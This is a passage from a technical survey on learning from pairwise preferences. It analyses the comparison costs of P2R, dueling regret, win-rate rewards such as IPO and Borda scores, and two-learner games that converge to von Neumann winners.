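C(ε, δ) episodes and Õ(d²/(α² g(ε)²)) comparisons,

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof first bounds the error in the measured labels. After m comparisons, ō is close to the true win probability. Since σ has slope at least α, an error in the win rate grows by a factor of at most 1/α when P2R converts it into a reward. With the chosen m, each measured label is within ε₀/(4√d) of its true value.

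If P2R measures at most d trajectories, the squared errors of the true reward add up to at most ε₀²/16. This is below β, so step 6 never removes r* from the confidence set. All candidates in B, including r*, agree to within 2ε₀ = g(ε), so the error in the labels from step 4 is small enough for the learner to tolerate.

P2R measures at most d trajectories. It measures a trajectory only if two candidates disagree about it by at least 2ε₀, so at least one of them differs from r* by at least ε₀. But that candidate is still in B, so it nearly agrees with r* on all trajectories measured earlier. The measured trajectories therefore form the kind of sequence that defines the eluder dimension, which limits their number to d. P2R thus makes at most dm comparisons.

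### Episodes and comparisons

P2R adds only one episode, the one that produces τ₀, because it otherwise labels trajectories that the learner would have collected anyway. Fitting a complete reward function before training would take more work unless a good dataset already existed, because it would require collecting trajectories from every part of the environment that might matter. Wang and colleagues point out that this exploration is at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. P2R doesn't need this separate step because the learner explores as it trains.

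If evaluators instead compared every trajectory the learner produces, their workload would grow with the length of training, and training would have to pause for answers in every episode. P2R needs answers in at most d batches. Once the candidates agree, the learner can run for any number of further episodes without another comparison.

This advantage depends on how well the learner tolerates errors in the reward labels. Wang and colleagues show how to make any learner robust by randomly rounding each reward to either 2H or −2H, with probabilities that preserve its average. Small label errors then barely change the distribution of rewards the learner receives. But this method tolerates errors of only 1/C(ε, δ), and substituting that into Theorem 4 gives a bound on comparisons that grows with the square of the number of episodes. The claim that the number of comparisons doesn't grow with the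 number of episodes is therefore useful only for learners that tolerate larger errors.

In tabular problems, the evaluator can compare individual state-action pairs, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues combine P2R with UCBVI-BF, a standard tabular algorithm, and obtain

Õ(H³|S||A|/ε²) episodes and Õ(H²|S|²|A|²/(α²ε²)) comparisons,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The second bound follows from Theorem 4, because d is about |S||A| and g(ε) is about ε/H. The reward differences lie between −1 and 1, where the logistic curve has a slope of at least 0.197, so 1/α² is about 26.

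Dividing the second bound by the first gives |S||A|/(Hα²) comparisons per episode. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, that is about 260, ignoring constants and logarithms. Wang and colleagues say that learning from preferences requires little or nothing extra. This is fair for interactions with the environment, but it may not be for human labour, which is often more expensive.

Comparing whole trajectories limits which learning algorithms are suitable, because the reward can depend on the order of events. Many algorithms produce policies that depend only on the current state and the time. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) shows how such policies can fail, using an example with two states, "off" and "on". Each episode starts in "off", and every later state is decided by a coin flip. The agent earns 1 if it takes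 action X until the state is first "on", and action Y from that step onward.

A policy with memory always succeeds. The state is off at the third step in half of episodes, and the right action is then Y if the state was on at the second step and X if it wasn't. These two cases are equally likely, and a policy without memory can't tell them apart, so it fails in at least a quarter of all episodes. Accurate reward labels don't prevent these failures, because a learner without memory can't represent the best policy.

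### The price of inverting a flat curve

The number of comparisons is proportional to 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the link function. With whole-trajectory rewards and the logistic link, the slope over the range from −H to H is smallest at the two ends, where the curve is nearly flat.

| Episode length H | Smallest slope α | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 26 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 91 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
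| 10 | 0.000045 | 490,000,000 |

The reason is that large rewards are hard to tell apart. A trajectory that is better than τ₀ by 9 loses about 12 of every 100,000 comparisons, and one better by 10 loses about 5. An evaluator would have to compare each trajectory with τ₀ tens of thousands of times to detect this difference, which is a tenth of the reward scale.

If the reference τ₀ had a reward halfway between the extremes, the differences would be at most H/2, and the factor for H = 10 would fall to 23,000. However, P2R takes τ₀ from a random policy, so it cannot control the reward of τ₀. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace the global minimum and reduce the exponential dependence on H, but leave this as an open problem.

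Less decisive evaluators would also help, because how often they choose the worse trajectory indicates the size of the reward difference. If they almost never choose it, estimating the difference takes a very large number of comparisons. If the link were σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/10)), an advantage of 1 would win only 52% of comparisons, but the factor for H = 10 would be about 2,600.

In theory, P2R could make fewer queries by asking for rankings of several trajectories at once. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, one ranking of K items contains about K/2 independent comparisons. P2R could therefore submit K/2 copies of τ and K/2 copies of τ₀ in each query, reducing the number of queries by a factor of about K. Wang and colleagues doubt that this would work in practice, since a person is unlikely to rank identical copies independently.

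P-OMLE also reduces the number of comparisons, but by modifying the learner itself. It builds on OMLE, an algorithm that keeps a set of plausible models of the environment and follows the policy with the highest value under any of them. Combining OMLE with P2R takes Õ(d³/(α²ε²)) comparisons, where d stands for the eluder dimension both with and without the added constants. One factor of d arises because OMLE tolerates errors of only about ε/√d.

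P-OMLE never converts comparisons into labels. It keeps every combination of reward function and transition model that explains the data almost as well as the best one does. In each round, it finds the policy with the highest possible advantage over τ₀ under any of these combinations, runs it, and has the evaluator compare the resulting trajectory with τ₀ once. The numbers of episodes and comparisons are both at most

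Õ( H² d_P |Π|² ln|P|/ε² + H² d ln|R|/(α²ε²) ).

Here P is the class of candidate transition models, d_P measures its complexity, |Π| is the number of exploration policies per round (often one), and |R| is the number of candidate rewards.

Wang and colleagues describe this as an improvement from cubic to linear dependence on d. It may be smaller in practice, because ln|R| usually grows with the number of parameters in the reward. If it grows in proportion to d, the second term is of order H²d²/(α²ε²), which improves on P2R's bound only when d exceeds H². Episodes and comparisons are also less separate in P-OMLE than in P2R, because the number of comparisons depends on how hard the transitions are to learn and the bound on episodes includes 1/α².

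### When comparisons don't determine the best policy

P2R requires the link function to be known and to have a positive slope. Wang and colleagues prove that neither assumption can simply be dropped. Both proofs use an example with two actions and three possible final states. Action b always leads to s₂, while action a leads to either s₁ or s₃.

Suppose first that evaluators never make mistakes, so the better state wins every comparison. The link function is then a step, with zero slope everywhere except at the jump. Suppose also that s₁ always beats s₂ and s₂ always beats s₃. Action a leads to s₁ or s₃ with equal probability, and action b always leads to s₂. The rewards 0.5, 0 and −1 for s₁, s₂ and s₃ fit every comparison, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. Action a has a mean reward of −0.25 under the first set, so b is better, but a mean of 0.25 under the second, so a is better. More data can't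 settle which action is better, because error-free comparisons determine only the order of the states, not the distances between them.

An unknown link function causes the same difficulty even when the answers are noisy. Let M[s₁, s₂] = 0.7, M[s₂, s₃] = 0.8 and M[s₁, s₃] = 0.903. The logistic link explains these probabilities with one set of rewards. They also fit a link made of straight lines, with slope 1 for differences up to 0.3 and slope 0.516 just beyond, and a mirror image for negative differences. If a leads to s₁ with probability 0.61 and to s₃ with probability 0.39, the two links favour different actions:

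| Link function | r(s₁) | r(s₂) | r(s₃) | Mean of a | Mean of b | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 | 0 | b |
| straight lines | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.005 | 0 | a |

The proof swaps the two probabilities in both the preprint and the conference version by Wang and colleagues. With the printed probabilities, 39% for s₁ and 61% for s₃, b is better under both links. The lemma is correct, and the example works when the probability of s₁ is between 60% and about 62%.

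The loss from the wrong choice is small in this example, about 1% of the distance between the best and worst states. In the example with error-free evaluators, the loss is 17%. In both examples, as in the lottery, the problem arises only because a is a gamble.

The von Neumann winner avoids the problem because its definition doesn't involve the link function. In the example with noisy answers, a beats b in 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2 = 50.5% of comparisons whichever link is correct, so the von Neumann winner always plays a.

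### One learner on both sides of a duel

P2R aims to find one good policy by the end of training, so the quality of the outputs that evaluators see along the way doesn't matter. It does matter if the evaluators are users of a deployed system, who would like both of the answers on their screen to be good. Kausik and colleagues therefore measure dueling regret:

Σₜ ( V(π*) − [V(π₁,ₜ) + V(π₂,ₜ)]/2 ),

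where V(π) is the expected reward of policy π, π* is the best policy, and π₁,ₜ and π₂,ₜ are the policies that produce the two outputs in round t.

One reduction treats the pair of policies as a single policy in an environment twice the size, where the reward is the first trajectory's reward minus the second's. The evaluator's answer is noisy feedback on exactly this difference, so an ordinary learner can maximize it, but the maximum pairs the best available policy with the worst.

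Kausik and colleagues prove that this reduction fails for every learner that is any good at its own task. Let π_min be the worst policy. The learner's regret in the doubled environment is

Σₜ ( [V(π*) − V(π₁,ₜ)] + [V(π₂,ₜ) − V(π_min)] ).

Neither bracket can be negative, so if the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, each part does too. The second policy must therefore approach the worst one, and the dueling regret per round approaches half the difference in value between the best and worst policies. If their values are 1 and 0, users' loss approaches 0.5 per round and stays there for as long as the system runs. A more efficient learner reaches this state sooner.

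Doubler and MultiSBM avoid this problem because the bandit algorithm controls only the right-hand option in each round. It can win more often only by finding better options, which the left-hand side later copies.

For multi-step problems, Kausik and colleagues repair the reduction by opening up the learner. They start from an optimistic algorithm, one that keeps a confidence set of models, each consisting of a transition rule and a reward function. Each round has three steps:

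1. List every policy that is optimal under at least one model in the confidence set.
2. From this list, choose the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, meaning that the models disagree about it the most.
3. Run both policies, collect the evaluator's answer, and remove the models that no longer fit the data.

A clearly bad policy is not optimal under any remaining model, so it can't appear in the duel. Choosing the most uncertain pair also makes the comparison informative. If the models disagree about the pair, the result helps shrink the set of models, and if they agree, both policies are already close to optimal.

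With feedback once per episode in an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, the dueling regret is at most

Õ( (|S|√(H|A|) + √(d_E d_C)) √T ),

where d_E is the eluder dimension of the reward class and d_C is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every reward in it. The regret per round therefore shrinks like 1/√T. This is the same rate that Kausik and colleagues prove for their algorithm when evaluators score single trajectories. Moving from scores to comparisons means learning differences of rewards, but that raises the eluder dimension by a factor of at most nine.

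The repaired reduction no longer works with every scalar-reward learner. Kausik and colleagues give versions for learners that use confidence sets and for learners that add bonuses to uncertain policies. Both require access to the learner's internal uncertainty estimates. Step 2 also searches over pairs of policies and pairs of models. The regret bound doesn't count this search's computing time, which would be prohibitive for a large neural network.

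## Using the probability of beating a fixed opponent as the reward

P2R needs a known link function because it converts win rates back into hidden rewards, and it needs many comparisons because the curve it inverts is nearly flat at the ends. An engineer can avoid both problems by using the win rate itself as the reward. Fix an opponent policy μ and define the win-probability reward

r_μ(τ) = the average of M[τ, τ'] over τ' ~ μ.

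The reward r_μ(τ) is the probability that an evaluator prefers τ to a random output of the fixed opponent μ, and lies between 0 and 1. Its definition uses no link function, so it exists for any preferences, including cyclic ones.

### One comparison per episode

The learner doesn't need to know r_μ(τ), because a single comparison is an unbiased sample of it. Draw τ' from μ, ask an evaluator to compare the two trajectories, and let o be 1 if τ wins and 0 if it loses. For a given τ', the average of o is M[τ, τ']. Averaging over the draws of τ' as well gives r_μ(τ). The procedure is:

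1. Choose an opponent μ and keep it fixed.
2. Let the learner run its current policy for one episode, which produces τ.
3. Run μ from the same starting state or prompt, which produces τ'.
4. Show an evaluator both trajectories in random order and record o.
5. Give the learner o as its reward for the last step and 0 for every earlier step, then return to step 2.

Under this reward, the value of a policy π is M[π, μ]. Because μ never changes, the same trajectory earns the same average reward in every episode, as scalar-reward learners assume. A learner that finds an ε-optimal policy comes within ε of the highest possible win rate against μ. If the learner's policies include μ or one at least as good, that highest rate is at least 1/2, since μ ties with itself. The new policy then beats μ with probability at least 1/2 − ε, whatever the preferences are.

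Evaluators have to answer a question in every episode, which P2R was designed to avoid. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) mentions the less demanding option of training a network to predict r_μ(τ) from τ alone. The learner can then train on the predictions without running μ again, but it may learn to exploit the network's errors.

Random evaluator errors do less damage here than in P2R. If an evaluator gives the wrong answer with probability q for every pair, the average reward becomes q + (1 − 2q)r_μ(τ), which ranks all policies in the same order as before. In P2R, an error rate of q = 0.1 would lower the label for a trajectory that should win 95% of its comparisons from 2.9 to 1.8. Smaller labels would shrink by a smaller proportion, so the ranking of policies with random outcomes could change.

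However, the signal does get weaker. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) studied a related method that compares each trajectory with others from the learner's current policy. When 25% of answers were wrong regardless of how clear the comparison was, the signal halved and training collapsed. The same error rate did little harm when the errors were concentrated on near-ties or came from a preference for whichever trajectory appeared first.

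### The Borda score

If μ chooses uniformly among a finite set of responses, r_μ ranks them by their Borda score. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya et al., 2015) defines an option's Borda score as its probability of beating another option chosen at random. This definition leaves out comparisons of an option with itself, which r_μ includes, but the ranking is the same. Some option always has the highest Borda score, whereas a Condorcet winner may not exist, and one of the paper's two web-search datasets had none.

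They also show that, with this reduction, a standard bandit algorithm finds the best option in about Σᵢ 1/(s₁ − sᵢ)² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, where s₁ is the highest score and sᵢ are the others. When all win probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8, no algorithm can do much better without further assumptions.

Choosing opponents at random can waste comparisons, though. If the two best of n options differ only in their results against a few others, most random opponents don't help separate them. In one such example, the reduction takes about n² comparisons, while an algorithm given the structure needs only about n log n. Jamieson and colleagues' algorithm searches for the few opponents that best separate each pair.

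The Borda score also describes what reward modelling does with preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, consider an idealized case with unlimited comparisons, in which both responses come from the same distribution μ and the reward r̂ can take any value for each response. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives

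r_μ(y) = the average of σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y')) over y' ~ μ.

The right-hand side increases with r̂(y), so r̂ and r_μ rank the responses in the same order. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a version of this result for hidden context, meaning information that affects the preference labels but isn't in the data, such as the evaluator's identity. Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to cyclic preferences therefore ranks responses by their chance of beating a fixed opponent. The gaps between rewards can still differ, which matters when outcomes are random or training includes a penalty.

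### The IPO objective

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, use the same reward for language models. Their method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), looks for the policy that maximizes

M[π, μ] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

averaged over prompts. The second term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref. KL is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over y ~ π, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They point out that ordinary RLHF with reward r_μ would solve this problem. The solution is

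π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(r_μ(y)/λ).

Because the reward can't exceed 1, the penalty always has some effect. Suppose y₁ always beats y₂, and μ and π_ref each produce the two responses equally often. The rewards are then 3/4 and 1/4, and with λ = 1 the solution gives y₁ 62% of the time. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these preferences would require an infinite difference in reward, so the policy would always give y₁, however large λ was. Small datasets often contain such preferences, because a response compared only once has a win rate of either 0 or 1.

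IPO computes the solution from recorded comparisons, without reinforcement learning. For a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l, it minimizes

( ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2λ) )².

For the solution π*, the difference between the two logarithms is (r_μ(y_w) − r_μ(y_l))/λ, which can't be determined from a single comparison. The method works because each response is compared with many others. If both responses in every pair are drawn independently from μ, a response's results average out to r_μ and the errors in individual pairs cancel.

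The opponent μ must also be able to produce every response that π_ref can. If μ can produce only y₁ and y₂, the loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities but leaves the probability of a third response y₃ undetermined. The later section on fixed datasets with a scalar reward gives a guarantee that allows for missing responses.

### Is win rate the right thing to optimize?

Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate against a chosen opponent is the only way to score a model from comparison data alone. They require a score to meet two conditions. For a fixed prompt and pair of responses, the score must increase with the probability of winning. For a mixture of models, opponents or prompt sets, the score must be the same mixture of the separate scores. Only averages of h(M[y, y']) meet both conditions, where h is any increasing function. With h(p) = p, the score is the win rate M[π, μ]. With h(p)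 = ln(p/(1 − p)) and Bradley–Terry preferences, it is the mean hidden reward minus a constant, so maximizing a hidden reward belongs to the same family.

Zhang and Ranganath's theorem takes the opponent as given, and its mixture condition is strong. The von Neumann winner is the policy that scores highest against its own worst-case opponent, and this worst-case score is not an average score against any one fixed opponent. The theorem's two conditions exclude that criterion from the start, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a fixed opponent to a game. Zhang and Ranganath treat games as another form of win-rate optimization, in which the opponent also learns.

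In their experiments, the difficulty of training mattered more than the choice of objective. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two dialogue datasets, with another model as the evaluator and the original model as the opponent. They varied h, the penalty and how they estimated preferences. No choice of h was consistently best, and giving the learner the evaluator's exact probabilities did not reliably help. The final training loss predicted the win rate much better than any of these choices did.

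On one dataset, models trained on the plain win rate with exact probabilities beat the original model in 65–68% of comparisons under the three weaker penalties, but in only 45% under the strongest. Perfect optimization would score at least 50%, because an unchanged model scores 50% and incurs no penalty. These results come from one small model and one reinforcement learning algorithm, so training may work better in other setups.

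IPO avoids that algorithm, but it computes its loss on the pairs in the dataset instead of the model's current responses, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend measuring the win rate directly when choosing which version of the model to keep.

### Two calculations

Averaging over opponents hides which of them a response loses to. In the A, B, C cycle, a uniform opponent gives these rewards:

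- A: (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3 ≈ 0.567
- B: (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.7)/3 ≈ 0.467
- C: (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.467

The learner learns to always answer A, as with the fitted Bradley–Terry reward in the background section, so it again loses to C 60% of the time and has a duality gap of 0.2. B and C earn the same reward, although the von Neumann winner plays C three times as often as B. The average loses this information because a uniform opponent cancels most of the effect of the cyclic part that Huang and colleagues separate out.

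IPO's penalty happens to help here. With a uniform reference model and λ = 0.1, the policy gives A 58% of the time and B and C 21% each, which reduces the gap to about 0.08. The gap can't reach zero for any λ, because the policy always gives B and C equally often.

The preferences in the second calculation have no cycle. Let M[A, B] = M[A, C] = 0.55 and M[B, C] = 0.95. A beats both B and C, so the von Neumann winner always answers A.

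| Response | against A | against B | against C | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.533 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.633 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.333 |

The learner chooses B because B beats C so often, but B loses to A 55% of the time, so the duality gap is 0.1. Checking the preferences for cycles would not have revealed this problem.

Strong stochastic transitivity fails here because A beats C less often than B does. When that condition holds, a response that beats another also does at least as well against every opponent, so any μ leads to the same best response. Otherwise, there is some pair in which the response that loses head-to-head does better against at least one opponent. The JEV tests described earlier suggest that such failures may be much more common than cycles.

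The damage can be much larger than in the table. For example, one of five responses, X, might beat Y every time and each of the other three 51% of the time. If Y always beats those three, its average win rate over the five is 0.70, while X's is 0.61. A learner would choose Y, even though X always beats it.

Jamieson and colleagues defend this kind of choice. In their example, one T-shirt design beats every other 51% of the time, while a second design loses to the first 51% of the time but always beats the rest. They think the second should clearly win. Choosing it is also less sensitive to sampling error, since a small mistake in the estimates could make the first design appear to lose to many of its rivals.

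How convincing this is depends on where the probabilities come from. If they come from one evaluator whose choices vary, winning every time suggests a large difference in quality. If they come from a population of evaluators with fixed rankings, winning every time shows only that everyone has the same preference, which may be slight.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before training can reverse the result, and Halpern and colleagues note that many developers do this. In the second calculation, the vote turns both 0.55 and 0.95 into 1, so A's average rises to 0.833 and B's falls to 0.5. The average then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule, so a Condorcet winner always comes first. In the A, B, C cycle, each response wins one contest, so all three tie.

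### How the answer depends on the opponent

In the cycle, each fixed response used as the opponent leads to a different answer.

| Opponent | reward of A | reward of B | reward of C | learner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | C |
| always B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| always C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | B |
| uniform | 0.567 | 0.467 | 0.467 | A |
| von Neumann winner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | any policy |

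Suppose a company deploys model A and trains each new model to beat the one before. It releases C, then B, and then ends up back at A, even though users prefer each release to its predecessor, with probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%.

Using the von Neumann winner as the opponent wouldn't help either. Every policy earns 0.5 against it, so the learner could return B, which has a duality gap of 0.6.

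In the second calculation, the learner prefers B to A whenever μ produces C more than one-ninth of the time, so small changes in sampling can decide the result. If a model answers A and B 45% of the time each and C 10%, and its own outputs serve as the opponents, the learner prefers A. If an engineer removes duplicates and samples the three distinct responses equally, the learner prefers B. Halpern and colleagues note that, in language data, the number of paraphrases of an answer often reflects how developers sampled and filtered the candidates.

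In a recorded dataset, the opponent is whoever wrote the second response in each pair. This could be an earlier version of the model, a rival's model or a human writer, and the person training the new model may not know which. Pásztor and colleagues describe IPO as optimizing the win rate against a reference policy, but in the original IPO paper the opponent μ is the policy that generated the data. The two descriptions agree only if the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset.

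Different responses may also have faced different opponents. If evaluators mostly compared good answers with good ones and poor answers with poor ones, both kinds would win about half the time, so raw win rates would not measure quality. A Bradley–Terry fit can correct for opponent strength if the preferences follow the model and enough comparisons link the two groups.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that the choice of opponent makes no difference under Bradley–Terry when a model can choose any response. This result can fail when outcomes are random. In the earlier lottery, the learner prefers the safe action *b* when the opponent also plays *b*. Against an expert whose outcomes are always worth 9, the learner prefers the gamble *a*, which sometimes yields 10, because *a* wins 14.6% of the time and *b* wins about 0.01%.

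### When to use a fixed opponent

A fixed opponent makes the most sense when the task specifies one. If a company wants to replace a deployed model, the old model is the natural μ, and the guarantee covers whether users will prefer the new model to the old one. A uniform opponent is reasonable if users would otherwise receive a random one of the alternatives, as they might in a T-shirt contest. The choice of opponent also matters little when preferences are close to strongly transitive and the model controls its own outputs.

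Even against the right opponent, a model with a high win rate can still have rare but severe failures. In an example by Yu, one option always has a value of 0, while another has a value of 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. If evaluators always recognize the better outcome, the second option wins 90% of comparisons even though its mean value is −1.1. A company replacing a deployed model would therefore need a separate check for severe failures.

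The opponent should also be roughly as good as the learner because, as with P2R's reference trajectory, responses that win almost every comparison are hard to tell apart. A learner that improves during training will eventually become too strong for any fixed opponent. Switching to a stronger opponent makes its responses easier to tell apart again but changes the reward, so the learner needs a guarantee that holds when the reward changes over time.

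## Solving the preference game with two adversarial learners

An engineer can let the opponent learn too, instead of replacing it by hand. Each learner still receives a scalar reward after every episode, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but the reward now depends on an opponent whose policy keeps changing.

### Two copies of one environment

A Markov game extends an MDP to several players: all of them choose actions, and the next state depends on every choice. Wang and colleagues build such a game by running two copies of the original environment side by side. Player 1 acts only in copy 1, where the state is s and the action a. Player 2 acts only in copy 2, where they are s' and a'. The transition probabilities therefore factor:

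P(next s, next s' | s, s', a, a') = P(next s | s, a) × P(next s' | s', a').

The two players act in separate copies of the environment, like two robots cleaning separate kitchens, and neither can affect the other's copy. They interact only at the end, when an evaluator compares the two trajectories. Player 1's expected payoff is then M[τ, τ'], and player 2's is 1 − M[τ, τ'].

Players in a Markov game can usually see the whole state, which here would include the opponent's copy. Wang and colleagues instead let a player's choices depend on the earlier states and actions in its own copy, but not on anything in the opponent's.

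To see why, suppose that an episode has two steps. A player may answer A, B or C immediately or wait until the second step, and evaluators judge only the answer. A player who could watch the opponent would wait, then reply to A with C, to C with B and to B with A. With the cyclic preferences from the background section, this policy wins 60–80% of comparisons against anyone who answers immediately. But the policy would be useless after training, when there is no opponent to watch. Under the restriction, the game and the original environment have the same set of policies.

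### An equilibrium gives a von Neumann winner

Wang and colleagues state in Proposition 11 that if (μ\*, ν\*) is a Nash equilibrium of this restricted game, then μ\* and ν\* are both von Neumann winners of the original problem. They say this follows immediately from the definitions, and the argument is short.

Because the copies are independent, player 1's expected payoff from playing μ against ν is M[μ, ν]. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching policies, so neither can gain by copying the other:

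M[μ\*, ν\*] ≥ M[ν\*, ν\*] = 1/2 and M[μ\*, ν\*] ≤ M[μ\*, μ\*] = 1/2.

The payoff at equilibrium is therefore 1/2. Player 2 can't lower it by switching policies, so M[μ\*, ν] ≥ 1/2 for every policy ν, which makes μ\* a von Neumann winner. The same argument with the players exchanged shows that ν\* is also a von Neumann winner. The two policies may differ if the game has more than one winner.

### From Sparring to an exact identity

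With a single step per episode, this setup is the Sparring algorithm of Ailon and colleagues. One bandit algorithm picks the left option and another picks the right. The bandit whose option the user chooses receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0. Ailon and colleagues had no proof for Sparring because each bandit's rewards depend on what the other does, and they worried that the two could get stuck together in a poor state. They also remarked, without giving a proof, that Sparring inherits the regret bounds of its two bandits if both are built for adversarial rewards. The two-learner algorithm of Dudík and colleagues followed a year later.

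Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, give a short proof that connects the two kinds of regret. Let xₜ and yₜ be the options that learners 1 and 2 choose in round t. The dueling regret against a fixed option k is

R(k) = Σₜ ( M[k, xₜ] + M[k, yₜ] − 1 )/2,

which measures how much more than half the time k would have beaten the options on display. Let R₁(k) and R₂(k) be the learners' ordinary regrets, each comparing what the learner earned with what k would have earned against the same opponent. Then, in expectation,

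R(k) = ( R₁(k) + R₂(k) )/2.

The proof starts with a single round, in which one learner wins and the other loses, so their actual rewards add up to 1. If learner 1 had played k, it would have earned M[k, yₜ] on average, and learner 2 would have earned M[k, xₜ]. Their regrets for the round therefore add up to M[k, xₜ] + M[k, yₜ] − 1, which is twice the dueling regret.

This identity holds for any preferences, including those that contain cycles or change from round to round. Progress on ordinary bandits therefore carries over directly to dueling bandits. For instance, a bandit algorithm that handles late rewards becomes a dueling algorithm that handles slow evaluators.

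Saha and Gaillard's main application uses a bandit algorithm that adapts to whether its rewards are stable or adversarial. With n options, the dueling regret grows at most like √(nT) over T rounds. If a Condorcet winner exists, the regret grows only like Σᵢ (log T)/Δᵢ, where Δᵢ is the winner's chance of beating option i minus 1/2. No algorithm can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor, and the method requires no advance information about which case applies.

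### Playing for the final state

When episodes have several steps, sparring needs a stronger learner, one that can handle an adversarial MDP, where the transitions stay the same but the reward function may change arbitrarily between episodes. An algorithm for this problem guarantees low regret, meaning its total reward is close to that of the best fixed policy in hindsight.

Wang and colleagues apply such algorithms when evaluators judge only the final states, so that M[τ, τ'] = M[s_H, s'_H]. Their Algorithm 4 works as follows:

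1. Start two copies of an adversarial-MDP algorithm, learner 1 and learner 2, each for episodes of H − 1 steps.
2. In episode k, take learner 1's current policy πₖ and learner 2's current policy π'ₖ. Run each of them once in the environment.
3. Show an evaluator the two final states. Let y be 1 if learner 1's state wins and 0 if it loses.
4. Give learner 1 its own trajectory, with reward y at step H − 1 and 0 at every earlier step. Give learner 2 its own trajectory in the same form, with reward 1 − y.
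5. After K episodes, output the average policy π̄. To run it, draw one of π₁, …, π_K at random and follow that policy for the whole episode.

The reward arrives at step H − 1 because the action taken there is the last one that affects the final state. Given the state s and action a at that step, learner 1's expected reward is

rₖ(s, a) = average of M[s_H, s'_H] over s_H ~ P(· | s, a) and s'_H ~ π'ₖ.

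This is a proper reward function because it depends only on the current state and action. If evaluators also judged the earlier steps, no function rₖ(s, a) could express the expected reward, and the algorithm would not apply.

The problem is adversarial because the function varies with the subscript k. It changes whenever learner 2 changes its policy, and learner 2 does so in response to earlier duels, including those learner 1 won. The rewards therefore have no fixed distribution and don't follow a schedule set before training.

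An algorithm designed for stable rewards can perform badly here. In the cycle, suppose learner 2 answers B for 1,000 episodes and then switches to C, which lowers the expected reward for A from 0.8 to 0.4. If learner 1 kept answering A and averaged all its rewards, the average would take another 3,000 episodes to fall to 0.5, even though A loses most of its comparisons with C.

### From two regrets to a duality gap

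Theorem 12 of Wang and colleagues converts the learners' regret into a guarantee for the average policy. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the adversarial-MDP algorithm after K episodes is at most βK^(1−c), for some c between 0 and 1. It is then enough to run Algorithm 4 for

K = (4β/ε)^(1/c)

episodes. The average policy it returns is an ε-approximate von Neumann winner, except with a probability of at most 2δ.

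To derive it, write π̄' for the average of learner 2's policies. The best fixed policy for learner 1 in hindsight is the best response to π̄', and the best fixed policy for learner 2 is the best response to π̄. The two regrets are therefore

R₁ = K max over π of M[π, π̄'] − Σₖ M[πₖ, π'ₖ],

R₂ = K max over π of M[π, π̄] − Σₖ (1 − M[πₖ, π'ₖ]).

Adding them cancels the learners' actual payoffs and leaves K:

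max over π of M[π, π̄] + max over π of M[π, π̄'] = 1 + (R₁ + R₂)/K.

A policy's duality gap is twice its best opponent's score minus 1, so

DGap(π̄) + DGap(π̄') = 2(R₁ + R₂)/K.

Neither gap can be negative, so each is at most 2(R₁ + R₂)/K. If both regrets are at most βK^(1−c), this bound is at most 4β/K^c, which equals ε for the K in the theorem. Each learner may exceed its regret bound with probability δ, which accounts for the 2δ.

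Adversarial-MDP algorithms usually measure regret against policies that depend only on the current state, while a von Neumann winner must not lose on average to any policy, including those with memory. This difference doesn't matter here because preferences depend only on the final state, and every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart that reaches each final state with the same probability.

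Learner 1's guarantee depends on both learners' regrets, because a learner that faces a weak opponent learns only to beat that opponent. Suppose learner 2 always answers B. Learner 1 has no regret if it always answers A, but A's gap is still 0.2. Learner 2 earns 0.2 per episode when it could have earned 0.6 by answering C, so its regret is 0.4 per episode. The gaps of A and B are 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to twice the combined regret per episode, as in the formula.

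Fast learners can also fail to reduce their regret. Suppose both always play the best response to their opponent's previous answer. Starting from A, both move to C, then to B, and then back to A. They play the three responses equally often and each wins half the comparisons, but either would have won 56.7% by always answering A. Each learner's regret stays at about 0.067 per episode however long they play, and the average policy keeps a gap of about 0.13. Low-regret algorithms avoid this by changing their policies gradually and taking the whole history into account.

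The formula also suggests that outputting an equal mixture of π̄ and π̄' instead of π̄ alone would improve on Theorem 12. An opponent's score against the mixture is the average of its scores against the two policies, so the mixture's gap is at most the average of their gaps, which is (R₁ + R₂)/K, half the bound in the theorem. If regret grows like √K, the same accuracy requires a quarter as many episodes.

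### The cost with few states

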